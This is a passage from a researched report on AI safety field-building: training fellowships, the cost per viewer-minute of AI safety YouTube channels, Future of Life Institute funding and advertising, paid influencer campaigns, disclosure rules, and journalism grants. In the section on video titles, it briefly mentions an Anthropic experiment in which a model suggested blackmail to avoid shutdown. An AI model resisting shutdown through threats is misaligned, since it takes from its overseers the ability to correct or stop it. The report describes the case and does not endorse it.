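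A defender of MATS in the same discussion imagines a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter from MATS estimates that one typical new safety researcher could make up for 100 new capabilities researchers, though they think 10 is also a reasonable guess. A better ratio may not help, however, if the extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer.

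Another critic points out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk. Anyone who credits those efforts for today's safety researchers may also have to blame them for the companies. Bergal replies that AI would probably have advanced anyway, with fewer people prepared for its dangers. Nobody can test that. Bergal's stronger argument is that AI companies now attract so much money and talent that a few more graduates will speed them up much less than the early founders did.

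Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, thinks the answer depends on the programme. He distinguishes between programmes that send people into jobs where the incentives favour more powerful AI and programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The distinction matters for public communication. A placement rate counts a safety researcher at Anthropic and one at a nonprofit as equal successes, but only the researcher at the nonprofit can criticise Anthropic without criticising their own employer.

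### Are there too many junior researchers?

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in 2026, according to Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's hiring needs. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. But experienced researchers who can supervise their graduates are scarce, so employers look for people who can work independently from the start. Advances in AI are also making junior staff less necessary.

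If Żurek is right, a new fellowship could train excellent people who then compete for the same few jobs. Its placement rate would look good as long as its graduates got those jobs, even if the total number of people in the field barely changed.

MATS has found it easier to recruit mentors than this suggests. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. By summer 2026 there were almost as many mentors as fellows. Some alumni also create jobs, since about 10 per cent have co-founded organisations. Still, mentoring someone for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing them for years. Żurek thinks new programmes would be most useful if they trained senior people, or people for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

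### Do the programmes favour people who already agree?

MATS scores applicants partly on "theory of change" alignment, or how well their account of reducing risk fits the programme's purpose. According to MATS's analysis, this score is an effective screen and takes few resources. Mentors later rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as skills and research, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* A reference from an AI safety organisation helps an applicant more than any other kind, which favours people who already have contacts in the field.

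Selecting for commitment makes sense, because a fellow who doesn't care about safety may take the training and leave for a better-paid job. But a programme could easily confuse commitment with agreement. An applicant who thinks current research methods are useless might look uncommitted to a reviewer who uses those methods, especially one reading hundreds of applications. Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography described how recruitment and shared beliefs reinforce each other in AI safety, and these selection criteria are one plausible way that happens.

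MATS has some protection against this because its mentors come from competing companies, a government institute and nonprofits, and research groups value different qualities in applicants. BlueDot's courses reach far more people, so its choice of readings could have a larger effect on what newcomers take for granted. It would help if BlueDot published how often students finish a course less worried about AI than when they started.

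### Who learns to explain AI risk?

Most programmes select and train researchers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that this leaves too few people for advocacy and for running organisations. Employers tend to fill even those jobs with former researchers, because so many people in the field have a research background.

In selecting applicants for its experimental research track, MATS bases 50 per cent of the score on research skills, 35 per cent on technical work such as programming, and 15 per cent on soft skills. An applicant who scored 5 out of 10 for research and technical work but 10 for soft skills would get 5.75 overall, while someone with 7, 7 and 3 would get 6.4. This formula is sensible for choosing people for laboratory work, but would be a poor way to choose a spokesperson.

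The policy programmes are smaller. Żurek counts about 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 17 people who had expressed interest in policy and strategy and to 107 who had chosen experimental research, although some chose both. Policy work usually requires an ability to explain technical subjects to non-specialists. Several policy fellowships did not fill all their places, which may mean that suitable applicants are hard to find.

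BlueDot's rapid grants could help a communicator with a small project, since they cover events and community work as well as research. But MATS had no communication track in summer 2026, so someone good at explaining AI risk to the public would have had to apply as a researcher or train elsewhere.

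## YouTube channels: what a dollar of attention costs

Someone who wants to explain AI risk to a large audience can start a YouTube channel without joining a training programme, and donors have paid for several such channels. Outsiders can estimate what a funder gets for its money more easily for a channel than for a fellowship or a think tank, because YouTube counts views and some creators disclose what they spend.

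### Four channels and who paid for them

Robert Miles was the first YouTuber to specialise in AI safety. He explains technical problems on his own channel and on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. He paid for his early videos himself and began asking for grants in about 2018. One of several grants he received from the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) was for $60,000. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, wrote that Miles's explanations were accurate, that he did not politicise the subject, and that he wanted to interest future researchers rather than reach as many people as possible.

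Rational Animations makes animated films about AI and about how to reason well. Open Philanthropy first gave it two grants totalling $285,000, then $1 million in 2023. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy announced about $2.98 million more over two years, but Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) records that the award was cut to about $1.5 million in January 2025. Before it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund had also given the channel $400,000.

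The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours launched its YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025 and pays for it. Aric Floyd presents the channel's long, cinematic films about AI and its risks. Drew Spartz runs AI Species, also called Species, where he tells stories about AI experiments and possible disasters. AI Species had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

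The table gives the costs that Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, collected in September 2025. The last column comes from Michael Dickens, who recalculated the results in a comment.

| Channel | Main sources of money | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | Long-Term Future Fund and his own unpaid time | About $1 million over ten years | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | $4.4 million | 5 |
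| AI in Context | 80,000 Hours | $126,000 for its first film | 36 |
| AI Species | Spartz, with some advertising income | $200,000, half of it for his time | 35 |

### How the formula works

Abramovitch wanted a measure that would let donors compare AI safety projects in the way GiveWell compares health charities. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), proposed this one:

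**Score = views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight ÷ cost**

The first three terms give viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. Some creators supplied their real watch time. For the others, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watched 33 per cent of a video.

The weights turn viewer-minutes into quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population and rises if the viewers have more influence, money or relevant talent. The fidelity weight covers how important a video's content is and how well the video conveys it. An average Robert Miles video scores 1, so if a funder would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video scores 0.5. The message weight runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely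 the message matches what the funder wants people to hear.

The cost includes unpaid work at its market rate and is net of any income from advertising and sponsors. This strongly favours commercially successful channels, since a channel that broke even would have a net cost of zero and therefore an infinite score.

Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. The fidelity weight is 1 by definition, and if the message weight is also 1, the final score is about 379.

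These weights can reverse a ranking. AI in Context's second film, released a month later, drew about 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, more than four times Miles's figure. Abramovitch had given the channel 0.5 for fidelity. If its audience were weighted at 4, as he weighted Rational Animations' audience, the film would score 288 and rank below Miles.

The weight of 12 therefore matters a great deal, and it is based on an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Four worked in AI safety, and he met most of the others at Mox, Manifund's venue in San Francisco, or at a local social event. They all mentioned Miles first, and three told him that Miles's videos were why they worked in AI safety. The poll is good evidence that Miles is well known in those circles, but weaker evidence that his average viewer is worth three of Rational Animations' viewers, since he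 started years earlier and shows his face on screen.

### The Super Bowl comparison

To show that YouTube was good value, Abramovitch compared it with a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which he assumed cost $8 million and reached 120 million people. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or about 8 per dollar. He multiplied this by 3, to get 24, because the viewers were mostly American. Good AI safety channels scored between 150 and 300.

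Much of that gap comes from the weights. Miles's score is about 16 times the Super Bowl advertisement's with the weights and about four times without. Elsewhere in the discussion, Abramovitch suggested that average income would justify a weight of about 7 for Americans. Using 7 instead of 3 would more than double the advertisement's score.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of producing a Super Bowl advertisement, which would lower the advertisement's score. But it also leaves out the benefit of reaching millions of people who would never choose to watch a video about AI risk, while a YouTube channel may reach the same enthusiasts many times.

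### Disputes about the numbers

Creators began correcting the figures as soon as Abramovitch published them. Michael Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, commented on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, that the analysis understated his watch time by a factor of ten. It had also put his costs at $24,000, when he had done only four weeks of funded work at $2,000 a week. He said his corrections raised his score from 18 to 389.

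Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but not the lower cost. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and Abramovitch thought the unpaid weeks should count too, bringing the total cost to $26,000, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi then divided the 4.15 million minutes for the whole period by that cost and got 160 minutes per dollar.

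Trazzi described the 389 as quality-adjusted, but it appears to be a plain count of minutes per dollar. He and Abramovitch also disagreed about the weights. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1, which makes the final score 16, and Trazzi eventually gave them 1, which makes it 160. Better data fixed the error in watch time, but it can't determine how much a minute on TikTok is worth.

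Miles also found mistakes in his own row. His channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated that his Computerphile videos added another 97.3 million. His grants came to about $300,000. The table below shows the effect of each correction.

| Figures used for Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With audience weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6M | $1M | 32 | 379 |
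| Real watch time on his channel | 46.4M | $1M | 46 | 557 |
| The same, counting only grants as costs | 46.4M | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 |
| Computerphile added, counting only grants | 143.7M | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The second row is probably the fairest. The third counts years of unpaid work as free, although some of the grant money paid for projects other than videos. The fourth includes Computerphile's audience but none of its costs. The choice of row can change his score fifteenfold, even with the same weights.

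The analysis probably overrated podcasts. Trazzi reported that viewers watched an average of only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts, so assuming 33 per cent would nearly triple their estimated watch time. The analysis also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views on the institute's channel. Trazzi attributed about 1 million of those views to the podcast and about 12 million to three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war.

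Some podcasts also buy views. Trazzi suggested looking for videos with very few likes, such as 50 on 20,000 views, a ratio he considered at least 20 times too low for a video that people had found by themselves. Abramovitch replied that paid promotion was a reasonable strategy and that a channel's costs already included it.

His reply works only if people actually watched for as long as the calculation assumes. He estimates that a promoted view costs about 3 cents and lasts about 15 seconds, or roughly 8 minutes per dollar. But if an evaluator assumes that every viewer watches a third of an hour-long podcast, the same 3 cents seems to buy 20 minutes, or 667 minutes per dollar. A channel could then top the ranking by buying views that lasted a few seconds.

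Dickens questioned whether minutes should count equally, because the first minute a person spends on a new subject probably matters more than the hundredth. Trazzi's TikTok clips ranked far ahead of everything else by views, with 217 per dollar. When Dickens combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, AI in Context came first, AI Species second, and the TikTok clips fifth.

Spartz defended longer videos by citing advertising rates. He said long videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per 1,000 views from advertising, and short videos earn 10 to 100 times less. Advertisers have a good reason to work out which viewers act after watching, but buying a product is very different from changing career or writing to a politician.

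AI in Context and AI Species did well under all these methods, and Rational Animations did badly under all of them because it had spent more than the other channels combined. Those results are more reliable than any particular score. But they describe past spending, and the analysis left out channels that had failed. A donor funding a new channel should expect it to do worse than the average surviving channel.

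### AI in Context's first two films

80,000 Hours published the most complete accounts for any of the four channels in a December 2025 retrospective. The channel's first film retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people. The second is about the day in July 2025 when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, called itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
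|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Published cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Dividing the second film's total cost by its viewing hours gives about $0.42 an hour, slightly more than the published figure. Its staff costs are less certain, because 80,000 Hours assumed that it took the same 450 hours of work as the first. The first film had been out for three months longer, but by December both were attracting far fewer viewers than at launch.

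The team had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At 50,000, with the same average viewing time, each hour of viewing would have cost about $20 instead of 11 cents. Most of the money was spent before anyone could know how many views the film would get, so the low price was partly good luck. The second film shows that luck was not the only reason, though each hour of viewing cost more than three times as much as it did for the first.

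The team credits the choice of topic, the storytelling, the production quality and Floyd's presenting. It also had advantages a new creator would lack, including a newsletter that went to 500,000 people. The science presenter Hank Green urged his followers to watch the second film, but the team saw no clear effect on the film's views.

By the time the third film came out in 2026, the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, according to 80,000 Hours, the parent organisation. The third film covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and includes people who disagree with the book. Partway through 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that people had already spent more than twice as many hours on its material as in all of 2024, mainly because of the films.

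An hour of watching is probably worth less than an hour of reading, because 80,000 Hours' readers have sought out its website and tend to be more engaged. The team thinks a video hour could be worth from a third to one three-hundredth of a reading hour. The equivalent of one reading hour would then cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first film, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The team says even the worst case compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile, but with a hundredfold range, others could easily disagree.

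According to the retrospective, the team has no good data on who watches or whether the films change anyone's behaviour. When asked about this in the comments, the team member who wrote it replied that "we don't know how much impact we're having". At that point, the team had not decided what it wanted viewers to do next. It tried to make the next steps clearer in the third film, and built a web page directing viewers to more information, training and opportunities.

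### What the measure rewards

The message weight gives higher scores to videos that agree with the funder. In Abramovitch's example, a donor most wants to persuade people to take up careers in AI safety and values a call to pause AI development half as much. A video calling for a pause would get a message weight of 0.5, so it would have to cost half as much as an equally clear video about careers to earn the same score.

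A video that argues against the donor's views gets a negative score, however accurate it is. A clearer explanation would lower the score further, because the fidelity weight multiplies the negative number. Abramovitch acknowledges that the scoring is subjective and invites donors to enter their own values in his spreadsheet. But when a few donors provide most of the money, creators have a reason to learn what those donors want to hear.

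The audience weight favours wealthy and technically educated viewers. Abramovitch and Chen considered using income as a rough guide, but thought it might be too controversial. Abramovitch argued that the field should care more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level real estate developer in Miami. This makes sense for recruiting researchers but less sense for public education, because the developer has the same vote as the student and may be just as affected by AI.

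Watch time also rewards creators for holding people's attention, whether or not they teach anything. Matt Reardon criticised AI in Context's first film for not making much of an argument, and 80,000 Hours says he thought the second film did better on this. The second film got less than a third as many views. Commenters accused both films of fear-mongering.

A small change to a video's title can greatly increase its views. Spartz told an audience of creators that he had made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and that it flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video went on to get 10 million views. The new title cost almost nothing, so it would score extremely well under the formula. A funder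 who thought the title misleading could reduce the fidelity weight, but if views had risen a hundredfold, the weight would have to fall by 99 per cent to cancel the gain.

AI in Context competes for clicks too. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch. There is nothing wrong with testing them, since a good film needs an audience. But a creator who sees the number of clicks every hour and never learns what viewers understood risks gradually getting better only at attracting clicks.

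The Long-Term Future Fund had praised Miles for resisting this temptation. Habryka also thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that it was a bad time for the field to grow, since newcomers might spread poor ideas or be hard to coordinate. The formula leaves out that concern because it counts every additional viewer who hears the right message as a benefit.

### Measuring understanding or action

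One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a charity distributes. Donors care about nets because they prevent malaria, and about videos because of what viewers do or understand afterwards. Abramovitch agreed that donors ultimately want things like career changes, protests and letters to the government.

The YouTuber Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives with a tool built by ControlAI, a British campaign group. Trazzi reported that about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5 per cent. ControlAI staff told him that a collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, had produced far fewer emails. Trazzi attributes the difference to Siliconversations spending the whole video asking people to send an email, instead of putting a link under a general discussion of AI risk.

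This is the best available evidence of what viewers did next, but a viewer may have sent several emails, and some viewers probably agreed with the campaign already. If funders paid per email, they would get more videos that tell people what to write and fewer that help them decide whether to write at all.

Many funders care more about career changes, but these take years, and people often forget what first influenced them. 80,000 Hours could get some evidence by tracking how many people use its new web page to find a course or a job and asking them a year later what they did.

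Measuring what viewers understand requires a different test. The maker of an interactive workshop called *AI Basics* suggested asking viewers questions during a video. The share of workshop participants who compare the importance of AI to the evolution of humans rises from about 10 per cent at the start to about 40 per cent by the end. But someone could leave with a stronger opinion and no better grasp of the evidence. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns through traditional media, has a similar problem because its surveys count how many people come to see AI as an existential risk.

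A better test would use factual questions with agreed answers, such as what an experiment found and what its authors did not claim. A researcher could show one group an AI safety video and another an unrelated video of the same length, then test both a month later. The test should also require viewers to give the best objection to the video's argument. That would reward a creator for explaining the subject well even if viewers disagreed with the funder.

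Advocates for other causes have struggled with the same question for longer. A staff member at Animal Charity Evaluators commented on 80,000 Hours' retrospective that there are many animal welfare documentaries but no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

### Fellowships for new creators

Chen, who runs Manifund, wanted to use the analysis to decide whether to train more creators. In a pitch to potential supporters of a fellowship called Mox Populi, Mox wrote that a dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 viewer-minutes and called this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". The fellowship would pay twenty creators to work in person for three months. But the average for established channels is weak evidence of how beginners will do.

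The Frame Fellowship, a smaller programme founded by Chen and Akshyae Singh, opened at Mox in January 2026. It chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for eight weeks in San Francisco. *The Frame Fellowship* advertised free flights, housing and meals, a stipend, and advice from Miles and the AI in Context team. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of the content they made during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

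Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, with an estimated 7 million views. The average is about 27,000 views each, although a few hits may account for most of the total. Many fellows at least doubled their audience. Singh does not give the programme's cost or the hours watched, so readers cannot compare its results with the 120 minutes per dollar in the original pitch.

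The fellowship brought in people unlike the field's usual recruits. Janet Oganah, who talks about AI and work on TikTok, told The Washington Post that about 70 per cent of her audience were women and that her followers included people in East Africa and the African diaspora. Weighting audiences by income would count many of these followers for less than a typical American viewer, even though few other AI safety communicators reach them.

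About 60 per cent of the first fellows later received funding or contracts, from organisations including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and BlueDot. This income helps creators who could not yet live on advertising, but it also means many of their first customers already hold strong views about AI risk. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* introduced a second group of 14, due to take part between August and November 2026. Singh also planned an "Amplifier" track for that round, which would place fellows inside AI safety organisations to spread the organisations' messages.

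## The Future of Life Institute and payments to online creators

The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations that funded or hired Frame fellows, can pay creators without first persuading an outside donor. Since 2021 it has been funded mostly by a very large, unconditional gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum platform, made that year.

The table shows what happened to the money. The figures up to 2024 come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which compiles US tax filings, and the 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*.

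| Year | Contributions received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5M | $0.5M | $2.4M |
| 2021 | $670.5M | $16.1M | $537.1M |
| 2022 | $0.02M | $379.0M | $11.6M |
| 2023 | $4.9M | $16.3M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $21.1M | $17.4M | $5.1M |
| 2025 | $45.2M | $46.2M | $4.3M |

Nearly all of the $670.5 million must be Buterin's gift, because the institute had never before received more than $3.3 million in a year. But the gift lost value after it arrived. The institute lost $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021 and $90.0 million on assets it sold in 2022, and the filings imply that its remaining holdings fell by about $61 million in 2022. After those losses, the gift was worth roughly $400 million.

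Most of this money left the Future of Life Institute in 2022, when it made $372.7 million in grants, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. Some probably went to a sister organisation, the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Habryka's Lightcone Commons. The foundation had assets of $147.7 million in 2022, according to Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation*. In 2025 the foundation gave the institute $45.2 million, more than 99 per cent of its revenue.

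The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page confirms that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, but it does not give the balance. At the 2025 rate of spending, the foundation's 2022 assets would last a little over three years. Investment gains or money held by related organisations could make the endowment last longer.

This arrangement gives the institute unusual freedom. It says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and it refuses money from governments, large technology companies and AI developers, including Anthropic. Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, is one of its five directors and has donated to it in the past. The institute's executive director sits on the board of the foundation that supplies nearly all its income, so no outside donor can easily threaten to withdraw its funding. The creators it pays don't have this protection against losing their funding.

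### The accelerator and the advertisements

The Future of Life Institute's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The 2025 total included $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, but the institute's public list of grants for that year totals $7.08 million. According to its *2025 Grants* page, the list covers only some institutional grants, and many others went through calls for proposals listed elsewhere.

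The listed grants include support for HITRECORD, a film and television developer, to make digital content about AI safety. Others support a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project on protecting families. The institute also funds journalism, including through the Tarbell Center, and says it has no editorial control over the reporting in one listed project.

Individual creators can apply to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*. The institute wants people who already have a following or a strong idea for reaching new audiences, and it particularly favours those who would cover AI safety regularly. The institute suggests YouTube explainers, a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter about research papers, or a podcast. An education channel could also apply for a short series on AI and jobs.

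By April 2026 the accelerator had funded 30 projects in about a year, and its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That would be $1.2 million a year, about a fifth of what the institute spent on marketing and communications in 2025.

In September 2026 the institute said it was prioritising content about the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, about new harms and incidents, and about ways people could lose control of advanced AI. A creator could cover an incident or a loss-of-control scenario and conclude that the danger was small. But the phrase "race-to-replace" already contains a conclusion, so a creator who thinks AI companies mostly build tools that help workers would have to reject the premise to make an honest video about it.

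The phrase is also a campaign slogan. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition supporting a statement that the institute published in January, Ekō asks people to "stop the race to replace". Someone who hears the phrase from a favourite YouTuber and then sees it in the petition could easily think that two groups reached the same view independently.

The institute's advertising costs much more than the accelerator. In February 2026 it launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign could cost up to $8 million. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, reported that about $1.2 million was for television, streaming and online advertisements in the state. The institute's 2025 accounts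 list $5.8 million for marketing and communications but do not divide it by campaign.

One advertisement praises the hands that built America and argues that "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work". Its quoted text does not mention extinction. This choice makes sense because the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety. But a voter persuaded by the advertisement learns almost nothing from it about the extreme risks that the institute exists to prevent.

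### Borrowing someone else's audience

ControlAI, the British group behind the tool for emailing politicians, has reached far more people by paying other YouTube channels than through its own. By April 2026, all the videos on its channel from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not give the prices, so these deals cannot be compared with the channels that Abramovitch ranked by cost per viewer-minute.

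Green took the money without adopting the sponsor's view. He told the newspaper he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the opposing arguments seriously and has interviewed people on several sides. ControlAI got access to viewers who trust Green, some of whom may have assumed he agreed with ControlAI's view more than he does.

Free advice may influence a video more than sponsorship does. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* that it spent about 20 hours helping the YouTuber Ego with a video that drew more than 4 million views. CeSIA checked facts, suggested angles and steered the video away from a tone it considered too gloomy. It also advised a smaller creator whose earlier videos had been more enthusiastic about accelerating AI, and was satisfied with the resulting video, which got 25,000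 views.

CeSIA estimated that Open Philanthropy had been paying the animated science channel Kurzgesagt about $2 million a year for about ten videos averaging 5 million views each, or 4 cents a view. CeSIA said it did not know the exact terms, and it counted videos on subjects far broader than AI.

More organisations are recruiting creators. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives in October, one aimed at the music industry.

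### How payment by views changes what people make

In late 2025, shortly before the Frame Fellowship opened, *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) proposed paying more than 100 small creators to turn AI safety research into short videos. The program offered $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views after a week, $200 for 50,000 to 100,000, and $400 for more. Ten creators had already joined and made more than 15 videos, with over a million views in total. Singh was seeking $10,000 to $55,000 in funding and had raised nothing with six days left.

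Another fund, for raising awareness of AI risks and campaigning for a pause, offered grants in 2025, with larger amounts for applicants who had a stronger record of views, shares, news coverage or protest turnout. It sought people who worked quickly and often, and ruled out slow projects. Unlike Singh's scheme, it rewarded past reach, so a creator with a large audience but little knowledge of AI could have an advantage over a knowledgeable beginner.

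Suppose a creator has three ideas for a month's work. The table compares what each idea would earn at a flat $4 per 1,000 views, under Singh's tiers, and on a fixed salary of $1,500.

| A month's work | Views | $4 per 1,000 views | Singh's tiers | Fixed salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful explanation of a study | 40,000 | $160 | $100 | $1,500 |
| Four quick clips about alarming headlines | 120,000 each | $1,920 | $1,600 | $1,500 |
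| One shocking clip that goes viral | 1,000,000 | $4,000 | $400 | $1,500 |

At a flat rate per view, the viral clip earns 25 times as much as the careful explanation, even if the explanation took much longer to make. Singh's tiers weaken the reward for a huge hit, because a video with a million views earns no more than one with 120,000, and they favor making many moderately popular clips. They also create odd thresholds, such as the one at 50,000 views, where one extra view could double a creator's pay.

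A salary lets the creator choose how to explain a topic without losing income that month. But the funder pays the same if nobody watches, and may still consider views when deciding whether to renew. A funder could instead pay a base salary with a small bonus for reach, and judge renewals partly on accuracy and on what viewers learnt.

Singh planned to review every video for accuracy before publication and promised creators freedom over how they presented the material. The review could help viewers by correcting misquoted results, but the funder could also use it to ask for changes to a video's argument, and a creator waiting for $100 has little reason to refuse. Publishing the reviewers' comments would make it easier to distinguish factual corrections from requests to change the argument.

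### Influencers who promote the industry's case

People on the industry's side of the argument also appear to pay by results. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Philip Dowdell for Model Republic, found more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" taken money to promote articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, so it has a side in the dispute.

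Dowdell followed the links in the influencers' posts. They usually went through a tracking address, with a code for the influencer and the campaign, before reaching the article. Many of the final addresses named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the click. In terms it used in 2023, Urban Legend promised to pay creators for "conversions", which can include clicks, sign-ups and donations. The company declined to comment on the findings.

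The investigation found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, some promoting sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China and others attacking "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety position. Most posts had no label, but one was marked as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the articles also looked like paid placements. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored content.

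The links are good evidence that the influencers worked through Urban Legend, but much weaker evidence about who its clients were. Someone else who wants the same policy as Nvidia could have paid for an article that helps the company. Several campaigns also attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which is hard to explain as part of a single industry effort. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) brought the findings to a wider audience the next day, but relied on Model Republic's investigation.

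A tracking code does not show what an influencer earned either. The best-known total for the industry's political money covers much more than influencers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the midterm elections to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. The total includes money from Anthropic, which has paid for campaigning in favour of AI safeguards, so it does not measure spending against regulation, let alone payments to influencers.

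### What creators have to disclose

The main US rule on paid endorsements was written for people who recommend products. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, expects them to clearly disclose any "material connection" to the seller. A material connection is a payment, gift or relationship that could affect how much viewers trust the recommendation.

If an AI company pays a YouTuber to recommend its chatbot, the YouTuber clearly has to disclose the payment. It is much less clear whether they have to disclose it if a charity pays them to warn about losing control of AI, or an industry group pays them to argue that regulation would help China, because neither message advertises a product and the commission has limited authority over nonprofits.

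Election law also leaves gaps. Federal rules require a notice on many paid online advertisements for or against a candidate, but they have generally not required influencers to label paid posts on their own accounts. The rules usually don't cover a post about chip exports that names no candidate. Political committees report their spending, but a report may name only the marketing firm that hired the influencers.

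Grants are harder to label than sponsored videos. A creator with a six-month grant may not be paid for any particular statement, but may still hope the funder likes the next video enough to renew the grant. If the creator disclosed the grant on only one video, people who watched the others would not learn about it from them.

The Future of Life Institute requires everyone it funds through the accelerator to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform. This rule is better than what the law seems to require, but it doesn't specify whether creators must mention the support aloud or can do so in the description, where few people look. CeSIA considers even its free advice a material connection, and says the YouTubers it helped named it in their descriptions. Singh's proposal describes a review before publication but no disclosure rule.

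On this evidence, AI safety funders have better stated policies than the pro-industry campaigns, which also have a worse documented record. But Dowdell counted missing labels only on posts that went through Urban Legend, and nobody seems to have checked creators paid by AI safety funders in the same way. The accelerator's web page does not name its recipients. If the institute published their names and the date and amount of each grant, anyone could count how many of the videos mention the grant.

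## The Tarbell Center: donors who pay for journalism

AI safety donors also pay for reporting in established newspapers and broadcasters, which people expect to be more independent than a YouTuber. Some of this money goes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Tarbell places reporters in newsrooms, makes grants for individual stories, and supports senior writers while they research long pieces. It also founded Transformer, a newsletter about AI.

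### How the fellowship works

Fellows start in June with about three months of full-time remote training in AI and journalism, including guest lectures and graded assignments. They then meet in person for a week, and from September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*.

Tarbell pays the fellows, so the newsroom gets a reporter without paying a salary. Fellows starting in 2027 will earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on their experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, will earn $115,000 to $135,000.

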